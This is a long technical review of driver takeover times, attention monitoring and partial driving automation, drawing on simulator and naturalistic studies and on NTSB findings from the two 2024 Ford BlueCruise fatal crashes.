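The effect of phone use depends on what the driver does with the phone. In one experiment in the review, younger and older drivers took over at 120 km/h with a 7 s budget, some of them during a phone conversation. Averaged over both age groups and three levels of traffic, the conversation added only about 0.15 s to takeover time, while going from light to heavy traffic added about 0.95 s. The small effect of conversation fits the meta-analysis, in which purely auditory tasks made little difference. But a conversation leaves the eyes free, so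 these results do not apply to a driver who is reading or typing a message.

Combining types of warning shortens takeover times slightly. In another experiment, drivers who were talking on the phone or watching a video received a visual, auditory or vibrating request, or a combination. Mean takeover times were 2.2 to 2.6 s with a single type and 1.9 to 2.2 s with a combination. Drivers responded no faster to all three types together than to the best pair. The standard deviation within each condition was about 1 s, so takeover times varied much more between drivers than between warnings.

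### Why the slow tail matters more than the mean

A time budget based on the mean is too short for slower drivers. For example, the younger drivers without a phone in medium traffic averaged 3.32 s, with a standard deviation of 1.44 s. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, about 42% of them would take longer than the mean.

The table shows when a warning must come for a car travelling at 33.4 m/s towards a stopped vehicle, as in the earlier example. It assumes braking at 1 g, which takes 1.7 s of the time budget.

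| Share of drivers covered | Takeover time | Warning needed before impact | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (a budget set at the mean) | 3.3 s | 5.0 s | 168 m |
| 95% | 6.0 s | 7.7 s | 258 m |
| 99% | 8.0 s | 9.7 s | 324 m |

With 5 s of warning from a monitor, four drivers in ten would brake too late to stop, even though 5 s would look adequate in a comparison of averages. For 99% of drivers to stop in time, the monitor would have to detect the problem almost twice as far away.

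The exact figures for the tail depend on the assumed distribution, and some of the slowest drivers might have hurried with less time available. But measured times also vary widely. In an experiment with a 10 s time budget, the median time was 3.5 s and the slowest driver took 6.7 s.

### Steering failures without a warning

None of these times applies directly to a silent failure at Level 2, where the driver must notice the problem and decide that the car will not handle it. This can delay action even if the driver looks at the hazard promptly. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers supervising Level 2 automation in a simulator began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, and closer to a collision, than drivers in manual control. It also found an isolated difference in when drivers first looked at a pedestrian, which it reported as possibly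 due to chance.

Mole and colleagues varied the severity of a silent failure. Twenty students and staff at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car on a bend at 8 m/s (18 mph), with their hands loosely on the wheel. A few seconds into each 15 s trial, the automation began to steer slightly too much or too little. The participants had to pull a paddle behind the wheel to take control, then steer back. Each completed 192 trials. The 28 failure conditions ranged from an abrupt failure to a drift so slow that the car would not leave the road before the trial ended.

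The researchers described each failure by *T*, the time in which the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. On average, the time left when drivers took over was

time left ≈ 0.33 + 0.36*T*

and the response time was the rest of *T*. The table applies this formula to the four failures that each participant met repeatedly.

| Time until the car would leave the road | Average response time | Average time left |
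|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

For each extra second a failure left before the car would reach the road edge, drivers waited about 0.64 s longer to respond. So they responded neither after a fixed delay nor at a fixed time before reaching the edge. One explanation is that drivers accumulate evidence of error and respond when it reaches a threshold, so a small error lasting several seconds can trigger the same response as a large error lasting one second.

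In half the trials, participants also listened for target letters in a stream of spoken letters, which added mental work without taking their eyes off the road. This reduced the time left at takeover by about 0.1 s, made it roughly 10% more variable, and weakened the first steering correction by about 12%. Measuring response time alone would miss the weaker steering correction.

Differences between trials by the same driver accounted for about 61% of the predicted variation in time left, and differences between drivers for about 35%. The slowest responses therefore did not come only from habitually slow drivers, and excluding those drivers would leave most of the variation in place.

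Participants left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25%. To estimate what might happen on real roads, Mole and colleagues considered a car that stops turning in a bend and continues straight ahead. If *R* is the radius of the bend, *v* the speed and *d* the sideways distance to the lane edge, the car reaches the edge after approximately

*t* = √(2*Rd*) / *v*

When a car is in the middle of a lane 3.65 m wide, its centre is 1.825 m from the edge. If the car goes straight on at a bend, its centre reaches the edge in 2.7 s on a motorway bend with a 2,000 m radius at 70 mph, and in 1.6 s on a rural bend with a 500 m radius at 60 mph. If the car is 1.9 m wide, its side starts only about 0.88 m from the edge and crosses the line sooner, after 1.9 s on the motorway and 1.1 s on the rural road.

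The researchers counted a simulated driver as leaving the lane if less than 0.5 s remained at takeover. For a failure that allows 2 s, their model predicts a lane departure in 1.3% of cases, or 4.4% when the driver has the extra mental task. These are best-case estimates, because the participants faced repeated failures with no traffic and little else to look at. When the researchers added 1 s to represent surprise, the model predicted lane departures in more than 75% of failures on both example bends. Surprise could add more or less than 1 s, but the result shows that drivers have little time to spare in a fast bend.

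### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

A participant who expects a failure every 15 s is very unlike a commuter whose car has driven well for half an hour. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested the second situation in three experiments with 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Each participant supervised a Volvo XC90 that drove almost perfectly while following another XC90 at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved to reveal either a stationary inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane.

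The test car braked by itself in the first experiment, but it neither braked nor gave a warning in the other two, which involved 76 drivers. The researchers had told these drivers that the system might not respond to objects in the lane and that they had to intervene. Sixty of them had attended classroom training with video examples. During the drive, a reminder appeared whenever a driver looked away too long or too often.

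Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. The system had failed at a design limit without warning the driver, as the Mach-E did when it failed to brake for a stopped car.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video to time the reactions of the 76 drivers. The obstacle first came into view about 11 s before the test car would reach it, disappeared behind the lead car, and reappeared at about 3 s. All but one of the drivers watched the road throughout the last 2 s. The drivers who avoided the obstacle all had their hands on the wheel and had begun to steer at least 1 s before reaching it. Of those who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

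Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no measurable difference to whether they crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 others (26%). The hands-on drivers also did not start steering sooner. A torque or touch sensor, or a camera tracking their eyes, would probably have classed most of the nine hands-on drivers who crashed as attentive. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that hands on the wheel might still help in other emergencies, such as a sudden steering error.

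The researchers' explanation is that the drivers expected the car to act, as 95% of those who crashed said afterwards. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows faster and faster. In manual driving, this growth soon prompts the driver to brake or steer. A driver who expects the automation to respond has a reason to wait, because the image also grows for a while before a working system brakes. By the time the image is growing faster than the driver expects, there may be too little time left to respond.

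The timing fits this account. Drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle started steering a median of 1.1 s before reaching it, compared with 1.9 s for those who reported low trust. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed.

However, the researchers asked about trust after the event, and drivers who had just hit something may have exaggerated their trust to explain why they had not acted. Expecting the car to brake also cannot fully explain the crashes, since 25 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle, most of them reacting almost as early as the low-trust drivers. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour, so they may also not have known what the traffic around them was doing.

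The 28% may not carry over to public roads. Volvo employees may trust a Volvo more than other drivers would, and the participants knew a safety driver was in the back. On the other hand, the empty track made it easy to steer around the obstacle. The stronger finding is that reminders, training and a rule about hands did not prevent a substantial minority of drivers from waiting too long.

### Displays that reveal what the car has missed

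If drivers wait because they think the car has detected the hazard, one remedy is to show them what it has detected. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Awareness to Intent*, a simulator study with 48 drivers. One display projected coloured boxes around detected objects in the driver's view of the road, another drew the car's planned path, and a third did both. A control group had no display. Each driver met six silent failures in a simulated town. The only clues on the displays were a missing box or a planned path that ran into the hazard.

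Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 recorded events, or about 15%. They did worse at night and when the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. On average, they took over 1.06 s earlier for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones.

The displays had no statistically significant overall effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found an indirect effect, in which drivers with a display rated their awareness of the situation higher, and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over. But drivers gave these ratings after each event, so taking over successfully may have raised their ratings. Only 12 drivers used each display, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

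The boxes alone raised reported awareness more than the combined display did, perhaps because the combination was cluttered. Both displays with a planned path raised trust, by 16 and 21 points on a scale where the average rating was 46. The added trust could be a disadvantage, because every driver who crashed on the Volvo track reported high trust.

The simulator paused as soon as a driver steered or braked, so a takeover counted as "successful" if the driver acted before the collision, whether or not the action would have prevented it. On average, drivers acted only 1.1 s before impact. A car that starts braking at 5 m/s² that late can stop before impact only if it is travelling at about 40 km/h or less.

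### Hazard type, distraction and signals from the body

Another approach is to measure the driver's state and predict whether they are ready to take over. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) recorded skin conductance, heart rate and blood flow in the front of the brain while 38 people used a simulator. The car issued a takeover request for either a pedestrian stepping into the road or a crashed car in the lane. Before the request, the participants had no extra task, held a conversation, or did a memory test comparing each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

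The type of hazard had a much larger effect than the extra tasks. Without an extra task, drivers took about 15 s from their first input to clear the pedestrian, but less than 9 s to clear the crashed car. The conversation and the memory test changed these times by less than 1 s, and the differences were not statistically significant. Drivers also braked harder for the pedestrian, at an average of 3.3 m/s² compared with 2.1 m/s² for the crashed car.

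This does not mean that distraction is harmless, because the measured time began at the driver's first input and left out any delay in noticing the request or reaching for the controls. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once per second, too rarely to detect the delays of 0.1 to 0.2 s that mental tasks caused in other experiments. Some of the difference between the hazards comes from the scenes themselves, since a pedestrian who stops in the road may force the driver to wait, while a crashed car can be passed.

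The body signals gave no simple measure of readiness. Drivers showed fewer separate skin-conductance responses during both tasks than with no task, but their overall level of skin conductance did not change reliably. They also rated the takeover as less mentally demanding after the memory test than after no task, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A monitor that treated low arousal or low reported effort as a sign of an unready driver could therefore flag a driver who was ready or miss one who was not.

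The driver's first movements may be more informative. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a driver with three limitations: uncertain judgement of distance, a strong reaction to objects that approach quickly, and a delay between deciding and acting. As the driver steers and uses the pedals, the model updates its estimates of these limitations and predicts what the driver will do. In tests with 41 drivers, it predicted hazardous takeovers more often and earlier than versions that did not adapt.

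A car could use such predictions to correct a bad steering or pedal input within the first few seconds. Sun and colleagues argue that this is necessary because having eyes on the road and hands on the wheel is only weakly related to taking over safely. But the model can adapt only after the driver starts to act, so it would offer little help to a driver who sees the obstacle approaching and does nothing.

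## Road studies of how drivers behave with partial automation

Researchers study how drivers' supervision of the automation changes over weeks of use by fitting ordinary cars with cameras and recording what drivers do on their own trips.

### Recording drivers for a month

In a naturalistic driving study, volunteers drive an instrumented car as they would their own. For NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, researchers lent each of 120 drivers one of ten cars for four weeks. A similar programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supplied the data for most of the studies below. Its cameras film the driver, the dashboard and the road, while a recorder stores the car's position and data from the car's internal network.

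Trained coders then use the video to label where the driver is looking, how many hands are on the wheel, and any secondary task, such as eating or holding a phone. Dark sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, and much else is not visible in night video, so the results leave out many drives in low sun or darkness.

Drivers also choose where to use the automation. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* reports that drivers of 47 vehicles had it on for 7.2 minutes of an average 22.8-minute trip, mostly on motorways. A simple comparison with manual driving would therefore partly reflect the difference between motorways and city streets.

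### Volvo's Pilot Assist

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) described a month-long study, conducted with MIT, of 20 Massachusetts volunteers. Ten drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel, and ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with only adaptive cruise control. The original article reported that Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

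IIHS has since replaced both figures. It found errors in the coding of the Volvo video, had all of it recoded, and excluded the Range Rover data. The corrected figures, more than 3 times and 17 times, come from the ten Volvo drivers in the revised paper by Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added two groups to the original ten drivers (group A). The ten drivers in group B drove after a software update that kept the automatic steering on more continuously, and the nine in group C drove after a further update that made the hands-on warnings more insistent. The table covers driving above 25 mph on limited-access roads, which removes most of the difference in road type. "Tasks" means handling a phone, the car's controls, food or other objects, and personal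 grooming.

| Group and weeks | Hours with Pilot Assist | Time on tasks, manual driving | Time on tasks, Pilot Assist | Both hands off, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 1.5% |
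| C, weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 2.0% |

Groups A and B were cautious at first and did fewer tasks with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but they more than tripled their time on tasks in the second fortnight. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on tasks from the start.

The best-known figure, a 17-fold difference in the odds of having both hands off the wheel, is based on little driving, as the hours column shows. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for about one hour in total and had both hands off the wheel for about four minutes of it. The figure compares the odds in that hour with the odds in manual driving, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 88. IIHS's correction describes it as a change since the start of the study, but in the later paper the increase over time is 9.6-fold. Group B's rise in tasks is based on even less driving, about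 36 minutes.

Group C, which supplied most of the Pilot Assist hours, used different software from groups A and B. The researchers also recruited its drivers by how many motorway miles they drove, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas groups A and B heard more about its limits. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may have led group C to relax sooner, but the study cannot separate this effect from those of software and training.

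It is also uncertain how much of the increase over time the automation caused. In AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), drivers who used Level 2 systems for six to eight weeks took up more secondary tasks as they gained experience, but the pattern suggested that the automation may not have been the direct cause. Drivers might relax in any car as it becomes familiar. The Volvo results partly support this, because groups A and C also spent more time on tasks in manual driving during the second fortnight. But familiarity cannot easily explain group B, whose time on tasks fell in manual driving and rose with Pilot Assist.

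### Learning the timing of the reminders

Attention reminders are supposed to counter this drift. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 drivers new to partial automation responded to them during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car's Autopilot measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. When it detected none for a while, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 s, it added tones, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

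The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. They ended 98% of the alerts at the silent first stage.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers had learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel and what input the sensor would accept. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points in the period from 10 s before an alert to 10 s after it. Glances away from the road and activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers also let go of the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

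These results show that alert counts can be a misleading measure of supervision. Escalated alerts fell by 64%, even though drivers spent more time with their hands off the wheel, their eyes off the road and their attention on other activities. The sensor detected nudges of the wheel, and drivers learned to nudge it without supervising the system. A camera would stop drivers from relying on nudges, but they could learn to look up just before its timer ran out.

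Even the count of first-stage alerts understates the change. In the first week, most alerts went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel but were not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. Multiplying the rates in the table by the share of alerts that began with no hands on the wheel gives a rough estimate of 50 hands-off alerts per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 190 in week 4. Hands-off alerts therefore nearly quadrupled, while the total rose by 26%.

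The first-stage alert also drew drivers' eyes away from the road to the central screen that displayed its message. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before the alert and 56% during it.

The reminders did help, because drivers learned to avoid the long lapses that lead to escalation, which are probably more dangerous than short ones. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them does little good. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a car could adapt to the driver's recent record, for example by giving the next alert sooner after several in the same trip, but they did not test this.

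The study did not compare partial automation with manual driving. The coders examined only the periods around alerts, so the study does not show how supervision changed over whole trips. Individual drivers also had a large influence, with one accounting for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

### When Super Cruise hands back control

The best field evidence on takeovers that follow a warning comes from General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free system that works on mapped highways and monitors the driver with a camera. MIT researchers recorded 14 Boston-area drivers, who each had a 2018 Cadillac CT6 for a month. Over 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, the system issued 265 takeover requests, about one every 21 miles. One driver received none and another received 52.

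Super Cruise issues takeover requests when it leaves its operational design domain, when the driver does something such as accelerating beyond its limits, or when part of the system fails. About 75% of the requests came in daylight and 91% on dry roads, but we cannot tell whether daylight or dry roads made a request more likely without knowing how many miles the participants drove at night or on wet roads. Only about 6% occurred on ramps, in construction zones or in tunnels.

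The researchers analysed the 187 requests for which they could see the driver's eyes and hands. Drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time before a request. They began to reach for the wheel about 0.6 s after the request, and by 1.5 s most had at least one hand on it. Drivers who started with no hands on the wheel took 2.4 s on average to resume steering, compared with 1.8 s for those who already had a hand on it.

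Both times are shorter than the 2.72 s average from the laboratory literature, but these were undemanding tests. Super Cruise keeps steering until the driver does, so a slow response did not leave the car without control. In 89% of cases adaptive cruise control also stayed on, so the driver had to take over only the steering. The drivers were also mostly watching the road already, which the camera encourages.

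The drivers' eyes took longer to settle than their hands. The share of glances at the road fell from 80% before the request to 69% after it, while the share at the instrument panel rose from 6% to 24%. Attention to the road began to recover only after 6.1 s, so a measure of hands alone would have classed these drivers as ready more than four seconds too early. The researchers think the drivers were looking for an explanation of what the car was doing. At 33.4 m/s, a car travels about 200 m in 6.1 s, so how quickly drivers understand a request could matter as much as how quickly they notice it.

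### Steering that the driver can share

If keeping a hand on the wheel saves about 0.6 s, carmakers have a reason to design steering that encourages it. Cooperative steering stays on while the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane. When Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners for *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist had cooperative steering, while Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stopped steering when the driver intervened.

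The owners watched videos of a car like their own overtaking a pickup truck and trailer. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel when the truck was close to the lane line, and 48% less likely when it had been weaving in and out of its lane. The two groups did not clearly differ on an empty road.

The effect is small in absolute terms, because few owners of any system said they would not touch the wheel. For the weaving truck, 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of GM owners said this, compared with 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners. These answers are also stated intentions, and people watching a video of a weaving truck know they are about to be asked about it.

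IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) offers a plausible explanation: drivers may hesitate to steer if they have to reactivate the system each time. However, most owners in every group, including Tesla's and GM's, believed that their system stayed on while they steered. If the design does affect drivers, it would therefore have to be through habit rather than through knowing how the system works. Cautious drivers may also prefer certain brands, although the analysis accounted for how often owners usually drove hands-free.

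### Takeovers that drivers begin themselves

For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips of system switch-offs from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models, a far broader sample than in the month-long studies. Openpilot equipment recorded the clips while either driving the car or logging the factory system. About 60% of the clips showed a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign. They focused on 6,206 clips in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic.

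In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. The median margin was only 0.08 s, and the driver's own input often causes the switch-off.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the 5 s after the switch-off than at any point in the 5 s before it. Across takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 s after the switch-off. A takeover can therefore begin well before the danger starts to decrease.

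However, time to collision can fall even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a collision. It starts to rise only when the car's braking relative to the vehicle ahead exceeds *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap, but half that rate is enough to avoid a collision. With a 30 m gap and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the thresholds are 3.3 and 1.7 m/s². A driver who brakes steadily at 2 m/s² relative to the vehicle ahead would stop closing the gap with 5 m left, although time to collision would fall at first.

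Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as hard braking or a small safety margin. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, a vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded tracking data, appeared there late, or did not match it. These look like the missed vehicles that perception monitors are meant to detect, and here the drivers intervened. The recordings cannot show which component was at fault, or whether the factory system's software had also missed the vehicle.

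The researchers then compared how the automation approached the vehicle ahead with how drivers typically braked after taking over. Drivers were more likely to intervene when the car closed in faster than this braking pattern predicted. But adding the comparison to a model that already used speed and distance raised its AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.765, so the comparison would add little to a runtime monitor.

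This dataset has no view of the driver, so it cannot show whether someone who took over late had been looking at a phone. It also contains only events in which the automation switched off, so it omits drivers who should have intervened but never did. The month-long studies could in principle record such failures, but the Volvo, Tesla and Super Cruise studies together cover only about 20,000 miles of partial automation, by 57 drivers in three car models. That is enough to show changes in where drivers look and keep their hands, but far too little to measure how often those changes lead to a crash.

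## What the monitors reported before real crashes

Most evidence on what monitors do in the last seconds before a serious crash comes from data that investigators recover from damaged cars. The most detailed account is the NTSB's report on two fatal crashes eight days apart in 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. NHTSA is investigating a different failure in Tesla's cars, which kept driving in poor visibility without alerting the driver in time.

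Case reports like these are good evidence of how a crash happened, because they can establish which alert came, when, and which software rule held back the next one. They don't show how often the same sequence occurs, because nobody recovers the data when a driver glances at a screen in the same way and gets home safely.

### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped. The Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda from about 1,300 feet (400 m) away, or 12 s at his speed. Street lights lit all the lanes, and some of the Honda's lights were probably on. Another driver, some way ahead of the Ford, had approached the Honda at 65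 to 70 mph and changed lanes in time.

The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. Ford's monitor sorts the driver's gaze into zones and counts only gaze at the windscreen as attentive. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel when the timer reaches its 5 s limit, the chime follows 3 s after the visual warning. The timer normally resets as soon as the camera detects a look at the windscreen, even for 0.2 s.

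The two surviving records are the short messages the car sent Ford when certain driver-monitoring values changed, for example when an alert began, and the last 5 s of gaze data, which a module in the car stored. The distances below assume a constant speed.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | Alert or gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 29 s | 970 m | Alert with chime, after 5 or 8 s of looking away |
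| 8 s | 267 m | Second alert with chime, after another 5 or 8 s |
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | 167 to 120 m | Central screen, 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | 120 to 107 m | Road, 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | 107 to 53 m | Central screen, 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | 53 to 40 m | Road, 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | 40 to 7 m | Central screen, 1.0 s |
| 0.2 s to impact | 7 to 0 m | Road, 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for 1 s of the last 5 s before the crash. (One passage of the NTSB report gives a maximum of 0.4 s, but the individual looks add up to 1 s.) Each look reset the timer long before it reached 5 s, so the car gave no alert. The software classed the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The confidence presumably measured how well the driver fitted the software's definition of attention. A sharper camera would have produced the same result because the weakness was in that definition.

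Each look at the screen was also shorter than 2 s, the maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend, and only the pattern of looks indicated that the driver was distracted.

The looks at the road were probably too short for him to recognise a stopped car. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in which people who briefly viewed road scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard. It also cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 s from collision just after drivers had looked back at the road. After looking inside the car for more than 1.6 s, drivers took 2 s on average to respond and crashed more often, compared with 1.5 s and no crashes after looks of less than 1.1 s.

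By those figures, the driver's last useful chance to brake was the look at the road that began 3.6 s before impact. A driver who recognised the Honda at once and braked at 1 g after 1.5 s would have stopped about 13 m short of it. If the driver had taken 2 s to respond, the Ford would still have hit the Honda, but at about 18 mph. By the next look at the road, 1.6 s before impact, braking could hardly have slowed the Ford.

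### A cumulative timer on the San Antonio record

The NTSB added the two long looks, of 5 to 8 s each, to the 4 s in the final log and concluded that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 s of the last 30 s. A cumulative timer, such as Euro NCAP's limit of 10 s away from the road within 30 s, is meant to catch this kind of pattern.

The sum is correct but covers more than 30 s. An alert comes at the end of a long look away, so the look that caused the first alert began 34 to 37 s before impact, and only its last second falls within the final 30 s. The recorded time spent looking away in the final 30 s is therefore 10 to 13 s. That still reaches the limit, and the true figure may be higher because the records have gaps.

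Nobody knows where the driver was looking during the 13 to 16 s between the two long looks, or during the 3 s between the second alert and the start of the final log. If a 2 s look at the road resets the count, the timing of a cumulative alert depends on where he looked during those gaps.

| Looks at the road in the gaps | When the cumulative alert would have come |
|---|---|
| None as long as 2 s | 8 s before impact or earlier |
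| One of 2 s or more just before the second long look, none as long after it | 6 s before impact at the earliest, perhaps not at all |
| One of 2 s or more between the second alert and the final log | Not after that look |

The car's final message to Ford is some evidence against the last row. The car sent it 6 s before impact, 2 s after the second alert. In the Philadelphia crash, a similar message 3 s after an alert recorded that the driver's eyes were back on the road. If the San Antonio message had the same meaning, the driver looked up for at most 1 s before the final log began, which is too short to reset the count. The cumulative alert would then have come at least 1.6 s before impact. That might still have been too late, because a driver with a 2.5 s takeover time would have needed 4.2 s at this speed, even with full braking.

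A shorter limit on single looks would have been more dependable. With a 3 s limit instead of 5 s, the alert for the second long look would have come 10 to 13 s before impact.

But the driver did get an early alert. Ford's second alert came 8 s before impact, which left enough time for him to take over in 2.5 s and brake at only 4 m/s². He seems to have looked up, since the car recorded no stronger alert, but within 3 s he was looking at the screen again. The car required only a brief glance. The second alert was also no stronger than the first, although it came only 21 s later, because both were at the same early stage of Ford's warning sequence. Mueller and colleagues' idea of adapting alerts to the driver's recent record would apply here. After a second long look away from the road within half a minute, the car could require several seconds of attention to the road or start to slow down.

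### Philadelphia, March 2024

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E hit a Hyundai Elantra in the left lane of Interstate 95. According to the police, the Elantra's driver had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius to help. He and the driver of the Prius died. The Mach-E was doing 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and had been in hands-free mode for less than a minute and a half.

The monitor gave one distraction alert, 26 s before impact, and recorded the driver's eyes back on the road 3 s later. For the last 5 s, it recorded her gaze as continuously on the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence. An image from the monitor's camera, taken 2 s before impact, suggests this was wrong. It shows her sitting upright with both eyes open, her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

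Investigators re-created her position in another Mach-E by matching the seat, steering column and arm positions. They asked a test driver to look at markers on the windscreen and the top of the dashboard, and then at a phone held upright or sideways above the wheel. The monitor consistently classed looking at the phone as looking at the windscreen. It correctly classed looking at the markers just below the windscreen as off the road, so the tracking was not simply too coarse. The camera is mounted on the steering column and cannot see objects that block the view between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

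The re-creation showed that the monitor would have missed a phone in that position. The NTSB says only that the driver was likely using one, because her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash and investigators could not examine the phone itself for other activity.

A cumulative timer using the same gaze data would have made no difference. The only documented long look ended at least 23 s before impact, so it could account for at most 7 s of the final 30 s, and the timer would have counted any time spent on the phone as time watching the road. The San Antonio monitor applied a poor rule to a correct gaze location, but in Philadelphia the location itself was probably wrong, which no timing rule can correct. Even accurate tracking might not have been enough, because if the driver turned to the phone only when the final log began, Ford's 5 s timer would have run out at the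 moment of impact.

She had also been drinking. Investigators used a hospital test from about three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. Another test found the main psychoactive ingredient of cannabis, but the result is hard to interpret because the sampling time wasn't recorded. The BlueCruise monitor checks only for distraction. Ford has a separate feature that infers drowsiness from variations in the driver's own steering, so it doesn't work while BlueCruise is on.

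Speed reduced the time anyone had to respond. The road's shape allowed a view of the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 m), assuming no traffic in between. The table uses a takeover time of 2.5 s.

| Speed | Time in view | Distance needed, braking at 1 g | Distance needed, braking at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 mph | 5.0 s | 131 m | 180 m |
| 45 mph | 7.9 s | 71 m | 91 m |

An attentive driver could have stopped from 71 mph only by braking very hard, whereas ordinary firm braking from the speed limit would have left about 70 m to spare.

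Even 5 s may be an overestimate. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped Elantra shortly before the crash and may have hidden it until then. The Ford stored only 2 s of data about the traffic ahead, too little to show when the Genesis changed lanes. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver had adequate opportunity to notice the hazard and begin to avoid it. Its reasoning is stronger for a driver at 45 mph than for one at 71 mph. The NTSB gave impairment, disengagement and speeding as the reasons she failed to respond. These may have interacted, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

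### Why neither car braked

Both cars were traveling above 65 mph, the speed above which Ford's cruise control was not designed to slow for stopped vehicles. Ford had set this limit to prevent false braking, and told investigators that it believed the rest of the industry weighed false detections in a similar way. Ford allows hands-free driving up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph drivers can take their hands off the wheel while the cruise control does not respond to stopped cars.

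Automatic emergency braking, the remaining safeguard, did not engage in either crash, although neither driver had switched it off. The Philadelphia car recorded its combined radar and camera data on the vehicle ahead.

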